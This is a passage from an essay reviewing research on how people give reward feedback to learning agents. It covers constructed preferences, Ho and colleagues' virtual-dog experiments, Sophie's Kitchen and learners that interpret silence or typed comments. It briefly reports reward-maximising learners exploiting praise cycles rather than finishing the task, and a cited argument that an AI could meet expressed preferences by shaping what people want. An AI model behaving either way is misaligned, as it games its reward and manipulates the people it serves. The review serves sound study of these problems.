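The first kind carries the feedback itself and becomes a target 𝒯 with a value $r_{fb}$, as the owner's remarks about the wooden table did. For comparisons, the value is a relation such as "greater than". The second kind becomes a context *C*, which may describe the teacher (what she knows, how tired she is), the interface (what it showed her, which inputs it offered) and the agent (the state of its model at that stage). The designer can train separate reward models for different contexts or give *C* to a single model as an extra input.

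Some remarks contain no praise or criticism and only provide context for interpreting other feedback. Metz and colleagues call this meta-level feedback. For example, if the owner says that her eyesight is bad and she has trouble telling small objects apart, the robot should put less trust in her judgement of how it sorted the screws, but trust her judgement of the soup as much as before.

Interpreting feedback according to who gave it preserves part of the comparison with social interaction that a plain reward loses. Suppose the owner's ratings average 4, her son's average 2, and each of them gives the robot a 3. She is disappointed, because 3 is below her average, while he is pleased, because it is above his. A reward model can learn this difference if its input identifies who gave each rating.

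It can also wrongly learn that the son is a harsh judge when the robot does worse in his room, perhaps because the floor is covered in cables. Correcting for his low average would then erase a real difference in the robot's work. The designer can't tell which is true from the ratings alone, but could show mother and son the same recording and compare their answers. Metz and colleagues similarly suggest varying the context while keeping the target fixed.

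The framework captures the teacher's expectations about the learner less well. Its "intent" records only whether the owner is evaluating, instructing, describing or none of these. It has no separate place for the owner's reasons or for Grice's kind of intention, which works by being recognised. One could put that intention into *C*, which can contain anything, but the framework doesn't specify how the robot should then use it.

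Metz and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. They distinguish communication from human to agent from communication from agent to human, and concentrate on the first. They also say their framework doesn't fully cover change over time or co-adaptation, the process by which teacher and agent adjust to each other. If the owner notices that the robot repeats whatever she praised, down to the detour around a chair that is no longer there, she may start to praise it less. Each of her later remarks would fit into the table, but a scheme that classifies one remark at a time doesn't describe the history between her and the robot that led to the change.

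### Preferences that take shape when someone asks

Calling feedback precise or unbiased assumes that the teacher has something in her mind for it to match. Metz and colleagues note that this assumption doesn't always hold, and that a true reward function may not exist when people judge by taste. Psychologists have raised a more radical version of this doubt.

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) begins with a joke about three baseball umpires, which two other researchers had used to describe views of what a preference is. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The evidence view of feedback is like the first umpire's view, since it holds that preferences exist and people report them with some error. Slovic thinks the research best fits the third umpire's view.

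Much of that research concerns preference reversals, in which two equivalent ways of asking produce opposite answers. In an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
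| Riskier bet | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

When people had to choose between the two bets, they picked each about equally often. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they put the higher price on the riskier one about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the riskier one higher.

The gap was larger still in a question about road safety. One programme saved more lives than the other but cost more per life saved, and 67% of people chose it. Other groups saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

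Slovic attributes preference reversals to two causes. When people choose between options, they favour the feature that seems most important, because it gives them a ready justification. Setting a price instead draws their attention to amounts of money, because their answer is also one. When the prizes were not money but things like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

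This is a problem for the best argument for the evidence view, which is that an agent can combine everything a person does into one estimate of her reward function. The argument assumes that comparisons, ratings and corrections all measure the same thing. If comparisons favour one option and ratings systematically favour the other, the combined estimate depends on how many of each the designer collected. The method of asking has fairly predictable effects, so a designer could try to correct for them, but would then have to decide which method gets the preference right. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced most reversals to people overpricing the riskier bet, but cautioned that this didn't make people's choices between bets their "true" preferences.

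The claim has limits. Economists tried to eliminate preference reversals by using real money and even by running the sessions themselves, in case psychologists made people behave oddly, but the reversals persisted. Economists eventually eliminated them in market-like experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can become consistent, then, although it's debatable whether they discovered preferences they already had or formed new ones in the market. Slovic also confines his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. The owner who can't stand the smell of a cleaner already knows that when the robot asks. An annotator comparing a clear answer that has a small mistake with a correct but muddled one may well have to work out which she prefers. She makes many such comparisons, but she doesn't have to rely on the answers she picks.

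If people construct some preferences as they answer, whoever designs the question helps construct them. Slovic quotes colleagues who wanted the designers of surveys on environmental policy to work as "architects" and not as "archaeologists", helping people to build a view they can defend. This influence is more troubling when it comes from an AI system than from a patient interviewer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that an AI system can be part of the process that generates the signals it optimises. It argues that satisfying people's expressed preferences then can't be the whole test, because a system could pass it by shaping what they come to want.

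### The reasons behind a choice

A person can state a stable preference and still convey very little. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept. Formally, it is only an ordering of two options, and it may stand for a tendency to choose one, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. People arrive at such orderings from reasons, many of which use "thick" concepts such as *healthy*, *funny* or *helpful*, which both describe and evaluate a thing.

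One proposal models a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options on each value separately, weighs the values against one another for the situation, and then decides. When a robot's owner picks a cleaner for the table, shine may outweigh smell and the effect on the varnish tonight because guests are coming. A robot that had learned the stages could work out that smell matters more tomorrow, while one that had learned only the final ordering would need a new comparison from the owner.

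The middle stage can also fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better and still not regard them as equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher income in one country should make that country the better option, but it may not. A reward model can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. If she has to pick, her answer is treated as evidence of which option is better.

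Standard methods also assume that preferences don't change and don't depend on other people. Lindner and El-Assady wanted models that could follow changes in how a person gives feedback, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are concerned with changes in what the person wants. If someone takes up an art to learn to appreciate it, it isn't obvious whether a helpful system should serve their present taste or the one they are trying to acquire. Other people's influence raises a similar problem, since a parent's concern for a child is part of what the parent wants, but some social pressures lead people to want things that are bad for them.

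Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept reward learning for limited systems in situations where people readily trade off their values, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. They also argue that annotators who train language models mostly judge how well an answer meets a standard set by their instructions, such as being helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report their own preferences. On this account, an annotator is more like an examiner than a customer. Her judgement can be wrong in a way that a customer's taste can't, and a developer can discuss the marking scheme with her. This view somewhat weakens the objection that people construct their preferences when asked, because the standard already exists, although she may still have to improvise when two standards conflict.

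Annotators also need sensible conversations to judge. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) claims that many preference datasets consist largely of nonsensical conversations, in which the annotator picks the less absurd of two unrealistic answers. The paper recommends studying what these datasets contain and treating values as something people construct in particular social and cultural settings.

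### The price of a better model of people

Lindner and El-Assady concede that researchers use simple models because they make learning tractable, and that more realistic models will probably make it harder. They also report that attempts to learn people's biases from data have had "mixed results".

One difficulty is that fitting a separate model to each person and setting leaves little data for each model. Suppose a designer has 1,000 comparisons from ten people. A single model can use all 1,000. If the designer instead fits a separate model for each person, in each of two settings and at each of three levels of tiredness, the 60 models have about 17 comparisons each. Each is more realistic in principle but could easily predict worse than the single model. As a compromise, Metz and colleagues suggest learning from everyone how people generally give a certain kind of feedback, then adjusting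 that model to the individual and finally to the session.

More data doesn't solve the other difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, which the noisy-rational model illustrates in one line. If *U* is what the person values, then

$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta U(c)} = e^{(-\beta)(-U(c))}$$

The left side describes someone who usually picks what she likes, and the right side describes someone with exactly the opposite tastes who usually picks what she dislikes. Both make the same choices with the same probabilities, so no number of choices can distinguish them. The standard model avoids this problem by assuming that β is positive. The problem returns when a designer allows for systematic mistakes and tries to learn them along with the preferences, and a preference for simpler explanations doesn't solve it.

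Something else has to limit which mistakes the model allows for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour *resource rationality*, the idea that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. On this assumption, a hasty choice is weaker evidence than a more considered one, and a failed plan can still reveal its goal. This rules out the opposite-tastes explanation, because nobody saves effort by reliably picking what they dislike. But resource rationality is one more assumption about people, and it describes how they reason more than whether they feel bored, intimidated or eager to please.

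A designer who lacks the resources to fully model the teacher can still ask her a few extra questions. Metz and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The designer can test how much the teacher knows about the subject, so that the system can give an expert's answers more weight on hard cases. The designer can also ask which pairs were hard to tell apart, so that the system can rely less on those comparisons. Neither would have revealed that the owner was expecting guests, but she could have said so if the app had included a text field.

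## Do people give machines rewards or messages?

A designer who treats feedback as a reward or as a message assumes something about the person giving it. In their paper on rewards and punishments as communication, Ho and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing two hypotheses, using the loop that kept Fido out of the house. The reinforcement hypothesis is that people give rewards and punishments so that a learner that maximizes reward will end up doing the right thing. The communication hypothesis is that people use them to mark actions as right or wrong, and expect the learner to work out what they want.

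For simple lessons, the reward and message hypotheses predict the same feedback. If a dog only has to press a lever once, a biscuit afterwards works equally well as a reward and as a message. The predictions differ when the dog can go back and earn the same biscuit again. A person who is sending a message needn't worry about this, but a person who is rewarding the dog should give less for the steps along the way or punish steps back more.

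A positive reward cycle in someone's feedback therefore suggests that she either isn't running an incentive scheme or is running one badly. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create such cycles by mistake. If she leaves the cycle in place after the learner has started to exploit it, that is stronger evidence that she isn't running an incentive scheme.

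### Judging single steps

The experiments used a three-by-three garden of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left, the house is at the top right, and the four tiles at the bottom right are flowerbeds. The correct route is up, up, right, right. The last step takes the dog into the house and ends the round.

In the first experiment, 40 people trained a "school" of 24 virtual dogs. Ho and colleagues recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and lost one person's data to a technical error. Each dog took one step, and together the dogs covered every possible step in the garden. After each step, the participant responded by moving a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. Ho and colleagues scored these responses from −1 to +1.

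The study focused especially on a six-step loop in which the dog takes the first three correct steps, cuts down through two flowerbeds and returns to where it started. If a person gave +1 for each right step and −1 for each wrong one, and counted leaving the flowerbeds as right, the loop would earn +2. Participants' feedback for the loop totaled +1.20 on average.

Ho and colleagues asked participants how a dog would weigh praise against scolding, because a loop containing both is worth repeating only if the dog comes out ahead. Of the 39 participants, 35 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing at all. The researchers counted a loop that included punishment as a cycle only if the participant's own answers implied that the dog would come out ahead. By this standard, 36 of the 39 produced at least one cycle. A general tendency to give positive feedback can't explain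 this, because feedback averaged −0.03 across all possible steps.

People taught in different ways. One group of 15 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another group of 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished any step into the flowerbeds. This is an even worse incentive scheme, because the dog can walk back and forth on the path and collect rewards without ever being punished. It also doesn't tell the dog whether each step was correct, and neither hypothesis predicted it. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson. Most of them had understood the task, since 11 of the 16 had mentioned the house when they described it beforehand.

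*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), the first published report of these data, adds that only one participant's pattern of feedback would suit a reward-maximising dog.

The slider mixed standard reinforcements (biscuits and shocks) with standard ways of telling someone something (praise and scolding). Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 new people. Half used a scale of physical treatment only (shock, tap, rub, biscuit), and half used a scale of words only (harsh scolding, scolding, praise, strong praise). Cycles appeared about equally often in both groups, in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people who used the physical scale and 35 of the 40 who used the verbal one.

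### A dog that improves

A sensible trainer might begin with generous rewards and withdraw them as the dog learns. An experiment with 24 unfamiliar dogs can't detect this. In the second set of experiments, each person trained one dog over several "days". The researchers had fixed the dog's behaviour in advance, so it improved whatever feedback it got. Participants don't seem to have noticed. In the first of these experiments, none of them rated the dog "not responsive at all". After a run of perfect days, the dog walked the six-step loop.

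| What people had seen before the loop | People | Average feedback for the whole loop | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps by different dogs (first experiment) | 39 | +1.20 | 0.83 to 1.61 |
| One dog, perfect for two days | 37 | +0.67 | 0.31 to 1.06 |
| One dog, perfect for seven days | 41 | +0.19 | −0.17 to 0.55 |

In the 2015 report, 24 of the 37 people still gave a net positive reward for the loop after two perfect days. After seven, the average net reward was no longer distinguishable from zero.

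That last result is difficult for the communication hypothesis to explain. Ho and colleagues reply that other loops may still have earned a net reward, and that a person who wanted to remove this one could easily have made it a clear loss with one harsher punishment. The reply is reasonable, but the experiment tested only this loop, and someone gradually weaning the dog off rewards would also give smaller ones as it improved.

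We would also expect them from a teacher who sees less need to comment on what the dog already knows. The participants did keep track of its progress. In the shorter experiment, their daily ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. Rewards for correct steps never fell to zero and were still around 0.4 after seven perfect days. So the data are a better fit for a teacher who comments and takes the learner's knowledge into account than for one who mechanically marks each step as right or wrong.

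### Learners that exploit the praise

In the third set of experiments, the learners responded to the feedback. Each of the three versions had 180 people, and each person trained one learner for ten days of at most ten steps. Two of the six kinds of learner were action-signalling, which means they learned almost nothing from repeats of the same feedback. The other four maximised reward: two formed habits by trial and error, and two planned ahead with a map of the garden. Each pair included one learner that expected a lot from steps it hadn't tried, which made it explore more.

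Ho and colleagues first checked that all six could learn the task. All six eventually did when a simulated teacher gave a large reward for entering the house and punished steps backwards or into the flowerbeds.

The human teachers did not find this strategy. They taught all the learners to keep to the path, but they were much better at teaching the action-signalling learners to go into the house. The reward maximisers tended to stay outside and collect praise. Planners generally did worse than habit learners. Ho and colleagues explain that when habit learners did go into the house, it was often because they had not discovered that the loop gave more reward.

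In the second version, the dogs no longer took occasional random steps to explore, so people could not mistake a detour for an accident. The third replaced the dog with Alex, a four-year-old with muddy shoes who had to reach the bathroom along the wooden floor without crossing a white carpet. The action-signalling learners were again easier to teach in both versions.

The teachers did not adapt to their learners in the way that would have helped. In every version, people teaching a reward maximiser cut the rewards for intermediate steps no more than other people did. In the first version, planners received slightly more for these steps than habit learners, by about 0.05 on the scale from −1 to +1. In the second, reward maximisers received slightly more for the steps nearest the house. Perhaps their teachers were coaxing them, since a dog that keeps turning back at the door looks as if it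 needs encouragement.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people keep using feedback to communicate even when it doesn't work. But participants may never have identified the problem, since each had just ten short rounds to realise that their own praise was causing the detours. The experiments show that the remedy isn't obvious to people, but they don't show that people would reject it if somebody explained it.

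### Perhaps people assume a short-sighted learner

The argument from cycles has a gap, because cycles trap only far-sighted learners. The people who produced them may have pictured a learner as short-sighted as TAMER, like a dog that wants its next biscuit and doesn't plan, rather than a dog that interprets what they mean. Their answers about scolding and praise don't settle which they pictured, because a dog can like the two together without being able to plan for them.

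Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, varied the discount factor directly. They recruited 791 people to train virtual dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog starts beside the door, and the teacher has to get it to go right from every tile. It can't learn what to do on the far tiles without visiting them, so the teacher must first get it to move left, away from the door, and then teach it to go right instead. Each person trained three dogs, in at most 40 steps each.

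Chuang and colleagues proved that a teacher who knows exactly how each learner works could teach all of their learners equally fast, and estimated that this takes 11 steps on average. If people do better with one learner than another, it is probably because that learner behaves more as they expect.

| Learner | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Reward maximiser, discount factor 0 | 47–51% |
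| Reward maximiser, discount factor 0.1 | about 47% |
| Reward maximiser, discount factor 0.45 | 35–37% |
| Reward maximiser, discount factor 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Action-signalling, adds up the feedback for each step | 30–33% |
| Action-signalling, averages the feedback for each step | 26–27% |

(The ranges cover two groups. One group could see in advance how each position of the slider would change the dog's plans, which made no detectable difference to their success rate, although they needed slightly fewer steps when they succeeded.)

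The first four rows are consistent with the earlier experiments, while the last two are not. In the first four, far-sighted learners were harder to teach. If people use feedback to mark actions as right or wrong, the learners that interpret it this way should have been the easiest to teach, but they did worse than the short-sighted reward maximisers.

Memory seems to be the reason. The reward maximisers in this study replaced 90% of their old estimate with each new piece of feedback, while the action-signalling learners kept everything. Suppose a dog has received −1 three times for stepping right, because the teacher wanted it to explore, and she now gives it +1 for the same step:

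| Learner | Its estimate of stepping right |
|---|---|
| Reward maximiser, discount factor 0 | 0.1 × (−0.999) + 0.9 × 1 ≈ +0.80 |
| Action-signalling, adds up | −3 + 1 = −2 |
| Action-signalling, averages | −2/4 = −0.5 |

Only the first dog now values stepping right. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people assume they can predict and steer the learner from moment to moment.

This result counts against the simplest version of the communication hypothesis, in which each press is a permanent judgment of an action. It doesn't settle whether people give rewards or messages, because a person who hears "not yet" and then "now" also acts on the latest remark. Mark Ho and Joseph Austerweil worked on both this study and the earlier experiments.

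Chuang and colleagues also report that people adapted their teaching. When they shuffled the order of each person's feedback for each step and gave it to simulated dogs, none of the dogs learned the task. The timing of the feedback must have mattered, as one would expect in a task that requires the teacher to reverse her earlier feedback. This is compatible with Ho and colleagues' finding that people can follow *what* a learner has learned and change their feedback accordingly, but have trouble seeing *how* it learns.

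### Rewarding what the robot has not done yet

The feedback people gave a simulated kitchen robot is harder to explain as reward, whether or not the learner is short-sighted. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach the robot, called Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The robot was an ordinary reinforcement learner with a discount factor of 0.75. The kitchen could be in about 10,000 different states, some of them disasters, such as eggs in the oven.

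People could send Sophie a positive or negative message of any strength, at any time, by dragging the mouse. If they clicked on an object first, the message was supposed to be about that object. The instructions described these messages as feedback and said that nobody could tell Sophie what to do. (In fact the algorithm ignored the choice of object, which the researchers recorded only to learn what people were trying to convey.)

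Seventeen of the 18 people taught Sophie the task, but many ignored the restriction to feedback. For eight people, fewer than half of the messages about objects were about the object Sophie had last used. Thomaz and colleagues then looked at messages people gave about the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of her. Leaving an empty bowl on a shelf is no achievement, so the praise only makes sense as a suggestion to pick the bowl up. Fifteen of the 18 people gave such messages, and several said in interviews that they had used the object messages to show Sophie what to use next.

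A reward maximiser would wrongly treat the praise as a reward for the kitchen's current state, with the bowl still on the shelf.

On average, 69.8% of the teachers' messages were also positive, and most people already leaned this way in the first quarter of the training, well before Sophie had earned it. Some believed that she would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have been trying to motivate her, or may have felt bad about punishing her. They may also have given up on negative messages because Sophie showed no immediate reaction and seemed to ignore them. If people were trying to motivate her, part of the praise was encouragement and carried no information about the action. The imbalance would instead be a product of the interface if people gave up on negative messages because she didn't react. The data don't show which explanation is right,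 and people who judged single steps by virtual dogs showed no such imbalance.

Cobot's users had mostly lost interest, and Thomaz and colleagues expected feedback to Sophie to tail off too. Instead, it became more frequent, and by the third quarter of training many people were giving about one message per action. In interviews, they said they had come to realise that their feedback was helping, even though Sophie's improvement showed only after a delay. They also noticed that messages about objects had no special effect, and many stopped sending them.

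So these teachers adapted, unlike those who had a reward-maximising dog. I suspect this is because it is much easier to notice that a message has no effect than to notice that praise is encouraging the wrong behaviour.

In a second paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the robot so that people could guide its next action as well as judge its last one. When a second group of users trained it, its learning improved significantly on several measures. The MIT Media Lab's project page for *Sophie's Kitchen* describes another change, in which the robot's gaze shows what it is about to do, so the teacher can step in before it makes a mistake. Follow-up work with modified versions of the game, involving 200 people in all, found that people taught a more transparent learner differently, which helped it learn. When teachers had a separate button for encouragement, they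 also used the feedback channel less for that purpose.

That last result affects how we should interpret all the others. With a single slider, people have to express correction, encouragement and advice as a number between −1 and +1. Some of the behavior that seems to show how people teach is therefore a result of the slider's limits.

### What people expect a punishment to do

The studies above infer what teachers mean from the pattern of their feedback. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, studied how people understand punishment. In four experiments, they found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something, and in some situations prefer it. They also found that people look for the message in a punishment and expect the offender to learn more when the message is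 easy to work out.

If punishment worked only through the harm it does, a harmless punishment should be useless. The results are therefore hard to reconcile with the reinforcement hypothesis, even in its short-sighted form. But three of the four findings concern what people expect or prefer, and punishers can be wrong about what works.

Ho and colleagues cite two other lines of research that support the same conclusion. In one, people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the wrongdoer indicated that he understood why he was punished. In the other, learners interpreted praise and criticism according to what they thought the teacher knew. If they believed she didn't know their ability, they took praise as good news and criticism as bad news. The pattern reversed if they believed she did know it, presumably because a teacher who praises you for something easy can't have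 expected much.

But people don't all take the same message from a punishment. MIT's *Learning from punishment*, a news article, describes experiments in which people read about an imaginary society where an authority punished someone. They rated how wrong the act was and how just, selfish or biased the authority was, before and after learning of the punishment. How much their opinions changed depended on their initial beliefs. *What people learn from punishment*, which sets out the researchers' model, suggests that this could explain lasting disagreements, for instance when an authority thinks it is doing justice and the person it punishes doesn't think the act was very wrong. A teacher who treats her feedback as a message runs the same risk, because the learner may see her differently from how she sees herself.

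### From dogs to language models

None of these experiments used a language model, and their results may not extend to the annotators who train one. The tasks were tiny, and the nine-tile garden had one correct route that everyone knew, whereas an annotator often has to decide what a good answer would be. The cover stories may also have mattered. People who see a dog or a four-year-old probably fall back on habits from dealing with dogs and children, and Ho and colleagues say they did not test how people would teach something described as a robot or an AI. Sophie was described as a robot, but only 18 people took part, and they knew more than most about machine learning.

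The participants' situation also differed from an annotator's. They trained one learner from start to finish, watched it respond, and in several of the experiments expected a bonus if it did well. An annotator rarely sees what the model learns from her, so she has little opportunity to withdraw praise as it improves or to notice that a signal isn't working. Pay was not the main difference, since Mechanical Turk workers are also paid, usually a dollar or two in these studies.

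The test also doesn't apply when annotators compare complete answers, because Fido's cycle can't arise there. It would matter if annotators rated every step of a long task, such as repairing a program. If they marked each step in the right direction as good, as most people did in the garden, a designer who added up their ratings could create a positive reward cycle that no one intended.

In the kitchen, people used the channel they had for whatever they wanted to convey. I expect this result to carry over best, because it depends least on dogs or gardens. Someone who presses "thumbs up" in a chat may mean that the answer was correct, that she is grateful, or that she would like more in the same style. But she can also type, which Sophie's teachers could not, and this may leave the button free for judging the answer, much as the encouragement button did. She could equally be more polite to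 a fluent model than people were to a silent dog, and then we would learn less from the button.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could show two groups of annotators the same answers, telling one group that the model will try to earn as many high ratings as possible and the other that it will use the ratings to work out what they want. If people use ratings as incentives, the first group should be more careful about what they reward. If both groups rate the answers the same way, the designer can't rely on annotators to account for how the model learns.

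## Do machines learn better when they interpret feedback as communication?

If people use feedback partly to tell a learner what they want, a learner that interprets feedback as communication should need less of it. The narrowest test of this concerns moments when the teacher gives no feedback. TAMER and COACH learn nothing from this silence, and it only lowered Cobot's average reward.

### Silence

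Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish. As Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), a dog with such a trainer can learn from not getting a treat. With a trainer who only scolds, silence would mean the dog had done well.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), turned this idea into a learning algorithm. They assume that the teacher judges each action right or wrong and makes a mistake with probability ε. If she thinks the action was right, she stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise rewards it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it. The chances of silence are therefore

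$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^- \qquad P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

Suppose ε is 0.1, and the learner begins by thinking that an action is as likely to be right as wrong.

| Teacher's habit | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Probability that the action was right, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 18% |
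| Comments on nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% |

If the first teacher had punished the action, the probability would have fallen to 10%, so her silence is almost as informative as punishment.

People have different habits when giving feedback. In the 227 training sessions that Loftin and colleagues examined, the teacher mostly rewarded in 125, gave feedback on both right and wrong actions in 93, and mostly punished in only 6. In the other 3, the teacher rarely responded.

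A learner doesn't know a new teacher's feedback habits. The algorithm I-SABL ("Inferring Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning") estimates them from situations where explicit feedback has already shown it the right action. If the teacher was mostly silent after mistakes in those situations, I-SABL treats her silence in other situations as disapproval. In the experiments, the simpler SABL assumed that every teacher comments on nearly every action, so it learned nothing from silence.

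Volunteers used these algorithms to teach a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points, and the dog had to run up, down, left or right to meet it.

| Study | Learner | Treatment of silence | Dogs that learned every response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SABL | Ignores it | 53% |
| First | Averages numerical rewards | Ignores it | 17% |
| First | Averages numerical rewards | Counts it as 0 | 19% |
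| Second | I-SABL | Infers its meaning | 50% |
| Second | SABL | Ignores it | 23% |

Only the second study tests whether learning from silence helps. In the first, SABL did better although it ignored silence, perhaps because it treated feedback as evidence of which action was right. But it also used only the latest signal for each action, so teachers could correct a mistake, while the numerical learners added up every signal. SABL did worse in the second study. Loftin and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of participants with dog-training experience, who were more likely to rely on rewards. Only 43 people took part in that study, and 26 finished training at least one dog.

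MacGlashan and colleagues object that SABL assumes feedback doesn't depend on what the learner can already do. That assumption is riskier for a learner that interprets silence. Suppose a dog has concluded that its teacher mostly rewards, as in the first row of the earlier table. After three rewards for the same action, the dog is 99.9% sure the action is right. If the teacher then stops commenting because the dog has learned the lesson, five silences lower that probability to 27%. Cobot's most satisfied users stopped giving feedback in this way.

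### Free comments

Silence can only suggest that an action was right or wrong, while a comment can also explain what to change. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied typed comments. They paired 208 people for a game in which one player, the learner, steered a robot around a field of coloured shapes. Collecting a shape gained or lost up to 10 points, but only the other player, the teacher, could see how much each was worth. The learner had eight seconds to collect shapes, then the teacher could type anything.

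Over ten rounds, 63% of episodes contained evaluative comments such as "Good job", 34% contained descriptions such as "pink circles are good", and in 6% the teacher told the learner where it should have gone. Teachers mostly gave descriptions at first, then shifted towards evaluation as the learner improved.

An artificial learner turned each comment into a number for its sentiment and a list of the features it was about. Praise applied to whatever the robot had just collected, "Top left would have been better" to the shapes in that corner, and a description to the features it named. The learner then looked for values of the features that would explain the sentiments. Descriptions are especially useful because they name specific features. If the robot has just collected two pink squares and a blue circle, the learner can't tell from "Good job" which of them the teacher liked.

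Teachers often left the sentiment out. A teacher who typed only "pink circles" usually meant that they were good, but the literal learner counted the remark as neutral, which pulled its estimate of the circles' value towards zero. A second learner, which Sumers and colleagues call pragmatic, had two extra rules. It treated a neutral mention as praise, and it lowered its estimates for features the teacher hadn't mentioned, assuming she would mention whatever mattered. A third learner was a neural network trained on the games between people.

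Another 148 people then taught one of the three learners:

| Learner | Average score, as a percentage of the best possible |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner outperformed the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). It nearly matched the human learners, even though the humans could also see their scores.

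This is good evidence that people's comments convey more than their literal content, but weaker evidence that a learner needs a model of the teacher's mind. The pragmatic learner had no such model, only two fixed rules whose strength the researchers had tuned. Part of its advantage came from correcting an obvious fault in the literal learner, which took "pink circles" to mean that pink circles are worthless, as few people would.

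### Instructions and descriptions

The fixed rules don't account for why the teacher chose one type of comment over another. In the mushroom example, a simulated expert could point to the right mushroom in the current patch or describe which features matter in every patch. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) gave real people this choice.

The experiment included 99 participants who passed the comprehension and attention checks, and each advised 28 tourists. Each tourist was about to visit one patch that the participant could see, followed by zero, one or three patches that nobody had seen. Participants chose from a menu of instructions to pick a certain mushroom and descriptions such as "spotted mushrooms are worth +1". They mostly gave instructions when the tourist was visiting only one patch and descriptions when the tourist was visiting more.

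The researchers then tested how well different artificial listeners chose mushrooms in other patches after one piece of this advice. A perfect listener would have earned 1.75 on average.

| Listener | Average reward in other patches |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a fixed number of patches | 0.83 or 0.91, depending on the number |
| Pragmatic, knows the number of patches | 0.93 |
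| Pragmatic, infers how far ahead the speaker was thinking | 0.94 |

The improvement came mainly from instructions. If the expert says to pick the spotted red mushroom, a literal listener knows what to do only where that mushroom grows. A pragmatic listener considers which values would have made this the best advice. Since the expert could have chosen any mushroom in the patch, the listener concludes that spots are probably a good sign.

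An instruction also suggests that the speaker was thinking only of the present patch, while a description suggests that she was planning further ahead. The last listener used this to decide how widely to apply the advice. It did slightly better than the listener that was given the true number of patches, because people's advice didn't depend on that number exactly as the theory predicted.

Participants also exaggerated less than the theory predicts. They regularly gave the true value of a feature even when a false one would have earned the tourist more. Sumers and colleagues suggest that a listener could learn even more by expecting honesty.

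The advice came from people, but conditions were favourable because the menu ensured that speaker and listener agreed on what every phrase meant. Each piece of advice also stood alone, so nobody could ask a question or correct a misunderstanding.

### Six kinds of feedback

If descriptions help with mushrooms, they might also help train robots, perhaps in combination with ratings and demonstrations. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including simulated walking robots, a robot arm and motorway traffic. They trained a separate reward model on each kind, then trained a policy against each model.

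All the feedback was simulated:

| Feedback | How the researchers produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | From the true reward collected in a clip of up to 50 steps |
| Comparison | By picking the clip with more true reward |
| Demonstration | By letting an expert policy perform the task |
| Correction | By letting an expert policy start where a clip began, if it then did better |
| Description | By grouping similar moments and giving each group its average true reward |
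| Comparison of descriptions | By picking the group with the higher average |

Other kinds of feedback often worked as well as comparisons, the standard choice, or better than them. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally gave the best results, though demonstrations worked best for a simulated swimmer. Descriptions also worked well when the researchers added random errors.

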